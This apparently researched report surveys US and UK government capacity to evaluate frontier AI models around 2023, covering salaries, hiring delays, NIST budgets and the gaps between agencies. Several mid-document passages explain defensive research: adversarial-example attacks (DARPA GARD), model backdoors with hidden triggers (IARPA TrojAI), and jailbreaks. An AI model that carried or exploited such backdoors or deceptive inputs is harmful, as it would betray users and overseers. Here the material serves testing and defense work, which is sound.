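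Few senior officials had the background to use a technical result. CDDO wanted more than 6,000 executives without a digital specialism to take basic training, and about 200 had done so by March 2023. A tester who found that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack might therefore have had trouble explaining to a decision-maker what the result meant and how far to trust it.

Later reviews describe little improvement. In an autumn 2023 survey by the audit office, 70 percent of government bodies called skills a barrier to using AI. In 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data roles advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

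### Two offers compared

In 2023 the highest salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, was $183,500. That spring Anthropic advertised for a prompt engineer to work out how best to instruct its models, at up to $335,000 excluding any shares in the company. The job involved much of what an evaluator does and paid up to 1.8 times the General Schedule maximum. Star researchers earned far more. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing.

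Federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job. If an agency had advertised for a model tester on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the new employee would have started around March 10, 2023, four days before GPT-4 came out. Waiting for a top secret clearance could easily have added another 100 days, pushing the start to mid-June. An employee who started before the clearance came through could have run unclassified tests, but could not have worked with colleagues on secret information about weapons.

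In the UK, the lowest tier of the Senior Civil Service, which includes deputy directors and a few very senior specialists, had a maximum salary of £117,800. Most technical staff ranked below it and earned less. DeepMind's accounts for 2016 show staff costs of around £105 million for about 400 people, or roughly £260,000 each.

Comparing those two figures exaggerates the gap, because DeepMind's staff costs include taxes and benefits and the civil service salary does not. On a salary of £117,800, a department also paid national insurance and pension contributions of about 30 percent, bringing the cost of the post to nearly £170,000. DeepMind therefore spent about one and a half times as much on its average employee as a department could spend on a deputy director. But the DeepMind figure was seven years old by 2023, and competition for researchers had grown since. A 28-year-old researcher might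 also care more about salary than about a generous pension.

Hiring into the UK civil service also commonly took about three months, and the most thorough security check, called developed vetting, took several more.

### Ways around the pay scales

The US government could exceed its normal pay scales for up to 800 posts that it considered critical, with salaries of up to $235,600, though agencies had used only a small fraction of these posts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act let agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, but generally not from companies, where most people with experience of frontier models worked. The US Digital Service hired technologists for terms of up to four years and had roughly 200 staff, most of whom worked on public websites and benefit systems.

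Nobody in government had a full list of the schemes for moving staff between posts. A 2020 executive order required OPM to compile one and explain how agencies could use these schemes to gain AI expertise. OPM did not ask agencies for the information until June 2023, and published the list in February 2024, according to GAO.

OPM also had the legal power to let agencies hire directly for hard-to-fill jobs, skipping parts of the usual competition. It authorized this for AI positions only after a presidential order in October 2023. GAO found in 2024 that OPM had also reviewed its hiring rules and issued guidance on pay under the same order. This supports Sam Altman's complaint about a "lack of will" more than the idea that the rules left officials no choice.

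UK departments could appoint outsiders for up to two years without an open competition, take people on secondment from other organizations and pay extra allowances to some digital specialists. A salary of £150,000 or more generally needed a Treasury minister's approval. DSIT attracted an AI researcher before the Taskforce began work, when Nitarshan Rajkumar joined from his PhD in April 2023.

Neither government is known to have published how many machine learning specialists it gained through these routes. Borrowing staff from AI developers would also have created a conflict of interest, since a tester on secondment from OpenAI would have been evaluating their own employer's product.

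### Was pay the main obstacle?

Low pay clearly discouraged people from joining the civil service. The National Audit Office concluded that public-sector salaries did not attract the talent the UK government needed, and the Taskforce admitted in its second progress report that it could not compete on pay. But it said researchers also stayed at leading AI organizations for the prestige and the chance to learn.

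Universities, like government, cannot match industry pay. In 2021 the median assistant professor of computer science in the US earned about $114,000 for nine months' work, and many new PhDs started on less as postdoctoral researchers. An experienced federal employee could earn more. Yet 84 new AI PhDs went into academia that year and two into government, and North American universities filled 89 percent of their open faculty posts in computing. Professors can choose their own research, publish it and often consult for companies on the side. Many researchers evidently accept lower pay for these freedoms, which few government jobs offered.

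Testing frontier models might have been one of the exceptions. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, note that no evaluation existed for many risks, so a government tester would have been doing original research. Doing this well would have required processors and access to models. A researcher who had to wait months for either would have had little reason to leave a laboratory that provided both.

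The cost of higher salaries was a minor problem. OpenAI probably had between 10 and 30 people whose main job was evaluating risks. If the US government had hired 20 testers and paid each of them $335,000 instead of $183,500, it would have spent about $3 million more a year. The President's budget request for 2023 included $1.8 billion for AI research and development outside defense, about 600 times as much. Pay rules were an obstacle to matching the salaries, but a determined administration could have asked Congress to exempt so few people.

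The lack of a mandate probably mattered more than pay in early 2023. Before the Taskforce, neither government is publicly known to have advertised a job testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so candidates had no such job to turn down over pay. The failed UK recruitment campaigns were for digital jobs in general, so they don't show how many people would have applied to test frontier models. Slow hiring would have been the next problem, because a team approved after GPT-4's release would not have arrived until the summer even if every candidate had accepted immediately.

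A mandate would not have guaranteed expertise either. The October 2023 order required many US agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, and nearly all chose an existing employee, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. Of 80 such officers, 45 had identifiable technology experience outside government, and fewer than half of those appear to have worked mainly on AI.

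## US bodies that tested AI systems

US agencies had tested AI systems for decades by the time GPT-4 came out. They measured how well software could recognize faces, translate documents or handle doctored photographs, and some of these tests were more rigorous than the ones OpenAI published for GPT-4. None of the agencies' publicly known tests measured whether a general-purpose model could help someone cause serious harm.

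### The Face Recognition Vendor Test

NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency, ran the best known of these tests, the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). It began in 2000, and from 2017 developers could enter at any time. Entry was free and open to companies and universities worldwide.

Developers wrote their software to fit an interface that NIST had published, so that NIST could give every entry the same commands. They ran the software on a few sample images, encrypted it and sent it to NIST with the results. NIST repeated the run to check that the software behaved the same way on NIST's machines. Developers submitted compiled programs, which a computer can run but people can't easily read, so they did not have to reveal how their software worked.

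NIST then ran each program on large collections of photographs that the developers never saw, including visa photographs, border-crossing images and police mugshots. The program turned each photograph into a template, a list of numbers describing the face, and compared pairs of templates to produce similarity scores. A pair counted as a match if its score reached a chosen threshold. NIST knew which photographs showed the same person, so it could calculate two error rates:

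false match rate = pairs of different people that matched / all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person that did not match / all pairs of the same person

A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. To compare programs fairly, NIST often set each one's threshold so that one in a million pairs of different people matched, and reported how often the program failed to match two photographs of the same person.

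Measuring a false match rate of one in a million takes a lot of data. Photographs of 20,000 different people make about 200 million pairs, which should produce about 200 false matches at that rate. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √200, or about 14 matches, which is 7 percent of the total. The real uncertainty is larger because each face appears in nearly 20,000 pairs.

NIST published the results under each developer's name. Developers could send an improved version every few months, so the results showed progress over time. When searching a large database for a face, the best software failed about 4 percent of the time in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. In 2019 NIST ran 189 programs on about 18 million images to look for differences between groups of people. Many programs comparing one photograph with another falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to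 100 times as often as white faces.

NIST scored companies' systems but did not pass or fail them. Police forces and border agencies could use the results to choose a supplier, and a company with a good score could advertise it.

### Applying the method to language models

In April 2023 Anthropic sent Congress a memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, proposing that NIST build something similar for large language models. Developers could voluntarily use this centrally run testing service to find risks before releasing a model and to compare it with competing models.

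Several parts of NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) would suit a testing service for frontier AI models. NIST could write the questions itself, keep them secret, test every model through a common interface and publish each model's score under its name. It could also repeat the test on each new version. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a comparison in which an outside body ran the same hidden test on competing models.

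Keeping the questions secret would have been harder. NIST's photographs stayed on its own machines because developers sent their software to NIST. Querying GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface would have sent every question to OpenAI's computers, and NIST would have needed OpenAI to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. To run the model on its own machines, NIST would have needed the weights and much bigger computers. FRVT ran on ordinary processors, and programs had roughly a second to turn a photograph into a template.

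Scoring would also have been harder than in face recognition tests, where two photographs either show the same person or don't. Experts can disagree about whether an answer gives real help with a weapon, as Anthropic's reviewers had disagreed about milder attacks. NIST could have avoided this problem with multiple-choice questions, but these would have measured what a model knew, not how far it could help someone carry out a plan.

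Companies would also have had different incentives. Face recognition companies wanted high scores, so they sent NIST their best software. A company whose model scored highly on a test of weapons knowledge might face restrictions, so it would have reason to prefer a low score. NIST would therefore have had to draw out the model's abilities itself, and it had gained little practice at that from FRVT.

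Anthropic argued that FRVT showed how testing could improve safety and encourage innovation as developers competed for better results. The improvement from 2014 to 2018 is consistent with that, but developers adopted deep neural networks in the same years and would probably have made large gains without NIST. The 2019 findings on racial differences are better evidence for public testing, because few customers could have discovered the differences themselves and the companies had little reason to publish them.

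### NIST's AI staff and budget from 2020 to 2024

NIST had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* Only a small part of either went to AI. The agency's yearly requests to Congress show its main budget line for AI, though NIST changed what the line covered and did not always report a separate figure. US fiscal years begin the previous October, so fiscal 2023 began in October 2022.

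| Fiscal year | Positions and money before any increase | Increase NIST requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No separate figure | 12 positions, $8 million | Request met |
| 2021 | 15 positions, $23.9 million | 24 positions, $27.4 million | At least $6.5 million more for AI |
| 2022 | 22 positions, $30.4 million | 16 positions, $15 million | At least level funding |
| 2023 | 22 positions, $30.4 million | 16 positions, $15 million | Little or no growth |
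| 2024 | No separate figure | $5 million | NIST's total research budget cut |

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Congress gave NIST the full $8 million it had requested for AI research in fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2021, NIST (2020) proposed to spend $25 million more on AI while eliminating 391 laboratory jobs, more than 350 of them scientific. Congress rejected that plan. It increased NIST's research account by $34 million and told the agency to spend at least $6.5 million more on AI, according to AIP and NIST's *Budget Update*.

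The budget line for fiscal 2021 also covered 5G wireless and navigation. Its starting figure of $23.92 million plus $6.5 million equals $30.42 million, exactly the starting figure for AI in the next year's request. NIST therefore seems to have carried the mixed line forward under the heading of AI, so some of the 22 positions may have had little to do with AI.

For fiscal 2022, NIST (2021) requested $10 million for a partnership with universities and industry on trustworthy AI and $5 million for its own research. Of the 16 new posts it requested, 10 were for specialists in using machine learning in areas such as manufacturing, materials and communications, five were for computer scientists, a statistician and a mathematician, and one was for support staff. Congress told NIST to keep its AI funding at least level, according to AIP's *NIST Budget*.

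NIST made almost the same request for fiscal 2023, again for 16 positions and $15 million. It now proposed to set up testbeds (shared test facilities) to evaluate AI systems regularly, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended in 2021. None of the job titles mentioned language models. The senior machine learning posts would have paid about $126,000, less than 40 percent of the top salary in Anthropic's advertisement for a prompt engineer. Anthropic found that NIST's AI funding had stagnated between fiscal 2022 and 2023.

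NIST made its next request in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* sought only $5 million more for AI, a third of what the agency had requested the year before. That money was part of a $20 million increase that also covered quantum technology, biotechnology and wireless communications. The full $20 million would have paid for 43 new positions, including four for computer scientists, 12 for biologists and 18 for engineers working on communications and public safety.

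Congress did not provide that growth either. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) shows that NIST's research funding fell from $890 million to $857 million in fiscal 2024, with up to $10 million of the $857 million set aside for a new AI Safety Institute. NIST's director told a House committee that the agency also had to freeze hiring, according to AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024).

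Before ChatGPT's release, NIST requested the same $15 million two years in a row, and the second request included a specific plan for AI testbeds. Congress could easily have afforded it. NIST might not have hired the right people with the money, since most of the new posts were for applying AI to other fields, but more computer scientists and a working testbed would have been useful in March 2023.

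### Anthropic's memo and the different staff counts

Anthropic recommended giving NIST 22 more positions and $15 million more than in fiscal 2023, and said this would double NIST's AI staff. These totals included NIST's own request for fiscal 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 11 positions. It probably reached that estimate by taking a quarter of the 43 new posts requested, because AI accounted for a quarter of the money requested. The list of job titles suggests the true number was lower.

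In January 2024, AP asked Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI advisor, how many people at NIST were working on its tasks under the President's AI order. She said, "we have more than a dozen people on the team and are expanding," which sounds like far fewer than 22.

The two figures can both be right. NIST's budget counted positions, including vacant ones. In fiscal 2021, for example, the AI line had 15 positions but the equivalent of only 11 full-time staff. The 22 positions probably also included researchers who used machine learning to study materials or radio signals, whom Tabassi had no reason to count as part of her team. Anthropic called its staff and funding figures approximate because some years' budgets combined AI with other programs.

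Neither count covers everyone at NIST who tested AI. Other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, helped pay for the face recognition work, so staff on those projects may not have appeared in the AI line. NIST probably had between one and two dozen people working mainly on AI measurement and standards in early 2023. That is similar to the number of full-time risk evaluators at OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that any NIST staff had tested a frontier model.

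Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It had begun selling access to its language model, Claude, the month before, in competition with much larger companies, and public safety scores could have helped a company with a reputation for caution. NIST had no power to regulate, so a voluntary test there would have been less of a threat than a new regulator. The memo cited the 2021 paper by Whittlestone and Clark to support its claim that government had fallen behind in assessing AI, and Clark worked at Anthropic.

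The memo's main figures are still reliable because they came from NIST's own budget requests. Anthropic also asked for less than the $25 million increase NIST had sought for AI in fiscal 2021. The company's interest is a better reason to question its preference for a voluntary test than to doubt that NIST was short of staff.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's main publication on AI in early 2023 was the AI Risk Management Framework, which it released in January. A law that took effect in 2021 had required the agency to write a voluntary framework. NIST requested comments that July, then held three workshops and published two drafts. More than 240 organizations contributed, according to Tabassi.

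The framework lists 72 recommended outcomes for managing an AI system, under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose an agency wanted to use a chatbot to answer questions about disability benefits. Under Govern, it would decide who was responsible for the chatbot and who could shut it down. Under Map, it would work out who would use the chatbot and what could happen if it gave a wrong answer. Under Measure, it would choose tests, run them and record the results, ideally with help from people who had not built the system. Under Manage, it would use the results to decide whether to launch the chatbot, fix it or abandon it.

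The Measure section calls for regular evaluations of safety, security, privacy and bias, among other things. But it does not include test questions, a scoring method or a score above which a model would be considered too dangerous. Each organization chooses its own tests and decides how much risk to accept. A developer that had not identified weapons or cyberattacks as a risk could follow the whole framework without running a dangerous-capability evaluation.

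NIST had good reasons to leave specific tests out of its framework. It wrote the framework for every kind of AI, and a test for a chatbot would be useless for software that reads X-rays. NIST also acknowledged in the framework that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many of the risks. NIST published the second draft in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, so any test in it would probably have been designed for an older kind of system. Companies can also keep using a general procedure after a particular test goes out of date.

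In March 2023, an official still could not have learned from the framework whether GPT-4 was dangerous. NIST began to adapt it soon afterwards. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress in May that the agency planned to apply the framework to systems like ChatGPT in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Setting Emerging Tech’s Standards Dominates NIST’s 2024 Goals* (2023). In June, NIST set up a public working group on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content.

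### Defense and intelligence programs

Two research agencies funded more technical work on how AI systems fail. DARPA, which supports advanced research for the military, ran a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. For example, a sticker on a stop sign might make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign.

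In a typical digital attack, the tester looks for a change δ to an image x that makes the model's error as large as possible while keeping every pixel within a small distance ε of its original value:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

In GARD, research teams built defenses against attacks on AI models, and evaluators measured how much accuracy the defended models kept under attack. The program covered images, video and audio, and produced public software for repeating the tests. Jailbreaks work in a way similar to these attacks, so GARD's researchers had relevant experience. But jailbreaks can be harder to evaluate, because judging a model's advice on chemistry requires a chemist, while a tester can see immediately whether a model has misread a road sign.

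IARPA, the equivalent agency for the intelligence services, ran TrojAI, which looked for backdoors in AI models. An attacker can insert a backdoor by tampering with a model's training, so that the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or a colored patch in an image. NIST ran the tests for TrojAI in much the same way as FRVT. It trained hundreds of models, put backdoors in about half of them and gave some to the research teams for practice. The teams then submitted programs that inspected a model and estimated the probability that it had a backdoor. NIST ran these programs on models that the teams had never seen.

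For each model, NIST calculated a score known as cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(p) if the model had a backdoor, and −ln(1 − p) if it did not

A program that always answered 50 percent would score about 0.69, and lower scores were better. The target was half that, about 0.35, which a program could reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of 71 percent. The scoring heavily penalized confident errors. A program that put the chance of a backdoor at only 1 percent would score 4.6 on a model that had one.

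TrojAI started with image classifiers and by 2021 included models that judged whether a review was positive or negative. Some used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to process the text. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and OPT-175B has about 1,400 times as many. TrojAI is still the closest publicly known precedent for deep access to language models by a US agency before GPT-4, because the testers had the weights and could examine them freely. However, they were looking for sabotage rather than testing what a criminal could do with a model.

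The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, created in 2022, helped the armed forces buy and use AI. An office later merged into it had arranged contracts with 79 suppliers, worth up to $249 million in total, through which defense organizations could buy testing. Most of this testing assessed whether a system was good enough for a military task, such as finding vehicles in drone footage or predicting when an aircraft part would fail.

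In an exercise in June and July 2023, the office gave five large language models military information, some of it secret, to test whether they could speed up routine staff work. In early 2024 it hired Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, to work out how the department should test such models, which suggests that it did not yet have a settled method.

IARPA was also at an early stage with large language models. In the summer of 2023 it invited outside experts to describe the models' biases, threats and vulnerabilities, so that it could plan research on them.

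### The Energy Department and the White House

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and ran some of the world's largest supercomputers. Their researchers used machine learning to speed up simulations, such as those of fusion or materials, and tested the models by comparing their predictions with experiments or slower calculations. Some laboratories also studied how attackers could fool AI systems.

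The laboratories also employed the scientists who design and maintain nuclear weapons. These scientists could have judged GPT-4's answers about such weapons better than almost anyone at OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that they did so for the government before the release. Anthropic later disclosed that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, had begun red-teaming Claude models in April 2024. Since the laboratories already had the experts in early 2023, the delay probably had more to do with access and a mandate than with finding them.

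The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advised the President and did not run tests. Its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, says automated systems should be tested before use but does not specify the tests. The National AI Initiative Office, also in the White House, coordinated AI work across the government, according to NITRD, a federal program for computing research. In May 2023 the White House announced that several leading developers would let the public test their models at a hacker conference that August. However, the companies would supply the models and outside groups would organize the event.

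None of these bodies is known to have published how many people it had testing AI, so the staffing entries in the table mostly describe who did the work.

| Body or program | What it tested | Kind of system | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, face recognition | Matching errors | Face recognition software | A small NIST team |
| DARPA, GARD | Resistance to deceptive inputs | Image, video and audio models | A program manager, with companies and universities |
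| IARPA, TrojAI | Programs that detect backdoors | Image classifiers and small language models | A program manager, NIST staff and outside teams |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Fitness for military tasks | Mostly image analysis and prediction | Defense staff and contractors |
| Energy Department laboratories | Scientific accuracy and some security | Mostly scientific models | Laboratory researchers, number unknown |
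| White House science office | Nothing directly | None | No known testers |

DARPA and IARPA normally put one manager in charge of a program and pay outside teams to do most of the research. This is a good way to get results from specialists, but it leaves the government with few employees who have done the work themselves. Many of the people who learned to attack a model under GARD worked for companies and universities, and the government would have needed a new contract to have them test GPT-4.

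### A strong base or a different technology

NIST was the main example for people who thought the US had a good base for testing frontier models. Anthropic wrote that NIST's standards work, risk framework and face recognition test had laid the foundation for independent assurance of AI. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, told Government Executive that the framework was an example of NIST's "outstanding track record," but he also thought the agency needed more money.

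NIST had run public tests of search engines since 1992 and of machine translation since the early 2000s, so it knew how to compare systems whose output could be partly right. For example, it could score a translation using both human judges and automatic comparisons with reference translations. NIST also had a reputation for neutrality, long practice at keeping test data secret, and statisticians who understood rare errors. A new agency would have taken years to build the same trust.

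But most of these tests measured how well a system did the one job its developer had built it for. GPT-4 could do thousands of tasks, including some that OpenAI had not intended. The US programs gave agencies little practice in finding the dangerous ones or judging whether the results would help a real attacker. The programs also used models small enough for the government to hold, while the largest language models belonged to companies that did not release the weights.

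The argument that frontier models were a different technology is therefore stronger for dangerous-capability evaluations than for ordinary benchmarks. With an account and a modest budget, NIST could probably have run a sound test of GPT-4's accuracy or bias within weeks of its release. Testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon would have required a new team with NIST's measurement skills, the Energy Department's knowledge of weapons, and experience in prompting large models. The government had the first two, but in separate agencies, and no one is publicly known to have been responsible for combining them.

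In its March 2023 budget request, NIST set a target of evaluating one benchmark on its new AI testbeds in 2024, rising to 10 in 2028. Without the extra money it requested, it expected to evaluate none through 2028. Even the funded target was small compared with what OpenAI had already done for a single model. Tabassi told AP in January 2024 that NIST would carry out some evaluations, as it had for face recognition, but would not do the red-teaming itself.

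## UK government AI bodies before the Foundation Model Taskforce

In the US, the experts in measuring AI systems and the experts in weapons worked for different agencies. The UK government had divided its expertise in much the same way. In early 2023, at least eight bodies in or close to government worked on AI or employed people whose skills a tester would have needed:

- The Office for AI, in DSIT, wrote AI policy.
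- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), also in DSIT, promoted trustworthy uses of data and AI.
- The AI Council, a committee of outside experts, advised ministers.
- The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), in the Cabinet Office, set digital standards for departments and tracked their digital staff.
- The No 10 data science team (10DS) analyzed data for the Prime Minister's office.
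- The Alan Turing Institute, a publicly funded research institute, ran AI projects with universities and companies.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) did research for the Ministry of Defence.
- GCHQ gathered signals intelligence, and its National Cyber Security Centre advised the country on cyberattacks.

No public record shows that any of them tested a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities before June 2023.

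### Policy staff in DSIT

The Office for AI's known work was in policy. In April 2023 its head of AI regulation explained the government's new AI white paper to outside advisers, according to minutes of the AI Council (2023). The white paper proposed that existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, so the office needed people who understood regulators more than people who could fine-tune a model.

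CDEI's work was closer to the technology. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2021), which republishes parliamentary records, called it the government's expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI. At the end of March 2023 it had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). That is slightly more than the 24 people OpenAI credited with GPT-4's safety and policy evaluations, but CDEI's staff also had to cover the use of data across the whole economy. The answer lists staff by grade, not by profession, so we can't tell from it how many were data scientists.

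CDEI's interim chair was Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. On June 6, Lawrence (2023) wrote to the Technology Secretary to warn against "simplistic narratives around existential threats." He wanted ministers to focus on practical measures already under way, such as the Online Safety Bill. Two months earlier, he had led a proposal for a national center to test AI models, so the letter does not show that he opposed evaluations.

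### Hogarth's single researcher

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, has described DSIT's staff in at least three ways. In his progress report of September 7, 2023, he wrote that the department had employed one "frontier AI researcher" when he arrived. Five days later, he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had found one researcher "with a background in machine learning" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The wording in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) was "just one AI researcher."

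The first version is the most credible because it makes the narrowest claim. Many data analysts have some background in machine learning, but far fewer people had worked on the most capable models. It would be surprising if a department that included CDEI had only one person with a machine learning background.

His figure of roughly 1,500 civil servants was a little low. In June 2023, Trendall reported a minister's figures in *DSIT made up of 800 DCMS staffers and 935 from BEIS*, and they total about 1,735. The department was still transferring staff, and the difference hardly matters because one researcher is less than 0.1 percent of either total.

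The Office for AI and CDEI both belonged to DSIT, so if Hogarth was right, neither had a frontier AI researcher. But his count leaves out the other bodies on the list, so it doesn't show that the UK government as a whole had only one.

The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and as a software engineer at startups in San Francisco, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. He was the only person at DSIT who might have been able to run an evaluation, but his job was to advise the Secretary of State.

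Accounts differ on when he started. According to the Taskforce's report, he joined DSIT in April 2023. But when he left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years in the civil service, which would mean he started around August 2022, before DSIT or ChatGPT existed. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* also described him as an adviser to both DSIT and its predecessor.

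He may have rounded 16 months up to two years, or he may have advised ministers in another role before joining DSIT. Michelle Donelan, who recruited him, had run the old digital department since September 2022, so an earlier start is possible. If he did start in 2022, the number of researchers at DSIT would be unchanged, but ministers had expert advice on language models before ChatGPT's release and were slower to act on it than the official account suggests.

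### Technical staff elsewhere in government

Downing Street had more direct technical support than most departments. When the Taskforce needed computers for fine-tuning models and studying how they work internally, it turned to Downing Street's 10DS team. The team therefore either had suitable computing power or knew how to get it quickly. There is no public evidence that it had used any to test a frontier model.

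CDDO was mainly concerned with the government's own technology. For its staff, the obvious question about ChatGPT was whether civil servants could use it safely, not whether a criminal could use it to cause harm. The government set up the Incubator for AI, a central team to build AI tools, only in November 2023, with 30 staff, according to PublicTechnology's *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff* (2024).

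The government experts best able to judge whether a model's answer was dangerous worked in defense and intelligence. Dstl's scientists at Porton Down studied chemical and biological weapons to defend against them, and GCHQ's staff understood how attackers break into networks. Hogarth told the Lords that AI companies had been working out the national security risks of their models without a connection to such experts in government. He had reason to emphasize this gap because his Taskforce was supposed to fill it, but his account is consistent with OpenAI's record of hiring outside specialists to test GPT-4.

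Neil Lawrence told the same committee that he suspected a lot of defense work on AI was already going on. He gave no details, and said that defense specialists had been hard to reach when he was gathering ideas for the Taskforce. In October 2023 the government published an analysis of AI risks that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Analysts had evidently been following the subject by then, but they could have written it from published research without testing a model.

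No UK government body is publicly known to have had the job, in March 2023, of organising a test of whether GPT-4 could help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The Office for AI could have explained which regulators were responsible, the National Cyber Security Centre could have described how such attacks work, and engineers at 10DS could have written software to send the model thousands of questions. Someone would still have had to bring these people together, get suitable access from OpenAI and decide what result would be alarming.

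In spring 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, assigned the equivalent of about seven full-time staff to a review of the market for foundation models, according to Parallel Parliament. Foundation models are AI systems, such as GPT-4, that are trained on very large data sets and can be adapted to many tasks. In September, the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) called for the government to fund a Centre for AI Evaluation.

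### The Turing Institute and its critics

The Alan Turing Institute might have seemed the natural place for such a center. Its March 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*, describes it as the national institute for data science and AI. The institute received public money and already worked with government, though it was not part of the civil service.

Critics of the Alan Turing Institute thought it had missed the most important development in its field, language models. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that official advisers had failed to notice them until ChatGPT made headlines, and that the Turing's recent strategy barely mentioned them. Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK." On June 13, 2023, former Prime Minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague proposed replacing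 the Turing with a new national AI laboratory (Times Higher Education, *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, 2023).

The most detailed criticism came later, in *How not to build an AI Institute* (Muffett, 2025), a blog essay that relies heavily on anonymous interviews. According to the essay, the 66-page strategy mentions large language models once. The only talk on generative AI at the institute's main 2023 conference was by Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic.

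The essay mostly blames the institute's structure. The government announced the institute in 2014, promising £42 million over five years, and left universities to run much of it. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their main jobs and often spent no more than two days a week there, so the institute struggled to build its own skills. Partner universities also expected to recover their contributions in research grants. In 2019 the five founding universities paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million.

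Adrian Smith, the institute's chief executive at the time, defended its record, saying it had given officials numerous briefings, run training and taken part in several roundtables on the subject. Michael Wooldridge, its director of foundational AI research, said "hindsight is a wonderful thing." Senior researchers said that language models had surprised the whole world and that it was unfair to single out the Turing.

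They had a point about the general public, but AI researchers had less excuse. In 2019, British newspapers reported OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-2 in full. That year Hogarth and a co-author also covered language models in their annual *State of AI Report*, which many people in the field read.

A government advisory paper from December 2022 refers to the Turing's Foundation Model program, which was consulting companies and public bodies about what the UK needed. The essay therefore also overstates its case when it claims that the institute's output did not mention language models at all until early 2023. On February 23, 2023, three weeks before GPT-4 came out, the institute held a symposium on language models for about 350 people. BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023), in a newsletter of the UK's computing society, praised the institute's "very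 proactive role."

The Turing also employed at least one person with relevant skills. The Oxford Internet Institute's evidence to the Lords lists Hannah Rose Kirk, a doctoral student and part-time data scientist at the Turing, who studied how human feedback shapes the values of language models. The Turing could probably have found enough researchers to run benchmarks on GPT-4.

The institute's defense and security program would have been the best starting point for evaluating dangerous capabilities. An essay otherwise hostile to the institute says the program had its own team and research agenda, and links to the intelligence agencies. But the institute's defenders pointed to briefings and events, and did not claim that it had tested a frontier model.

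### The AI Council's memo and its proving ground

The AI Council had about 20 members, among them the chief operating officer of DeepMind and the heads of the Alan Turing Institute and of Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients. Members sat as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers, according to the UK government publication *AI Council*. The Office for AI provided the secretariat. The council could recommend testing but was not set up to carry it out.

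Shortly after ChatGPT's release, the AI Council drafted a memo for ministers, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). Ministers had the memo before GPT-4 came out. It warned that the UK was behind in language models and that new threats could appear within two to five years. For example, a model might scan software for weaknesses and write programs to exploit them, or search the whole web to identify undercover agents.

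But the memo did not propose testing for these abilities. It mainly urged the government to develop a national language model, buy AI for public services and support British companies. It recommended working with applied AI specialists that were British founded, headquartered and owned. Marc Warner, who sat on the council, was chief executive of Faculty, which could have expected to benefit from this.

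By April, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, a follow-up briefing by Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023), had moved testing to the top of a list of seven things the UK should be able to do with foundation models. It called for rigorous tests of what the models could and couldn't do, and proposed a national "proving ground" for this work.

Their model was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the US created in 1915 because it feared it was falling behind Europe in aviation. By the Second World War, NACA was testing each new military aircraft before it went into service. Its engineers used wind tunnels and test flights to find faults in aircraft that other organizations had built, then worked with the manufacturers to fix them. NACA also set the first national standards for how an aircraft should handle.

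The comparison with NACA is a good argument for a public testing body that doesn't build its own models. Like NACA's engineers, its staff could gain experience from many companies' products and improve their test methods. But the US military was buying the aircraft, so manufacturers had a strong reason to hand them over. OpenAI had customers worldwide and did not depend on the British government. The briefing did not explain how the proving ground would get access to a model before its release.

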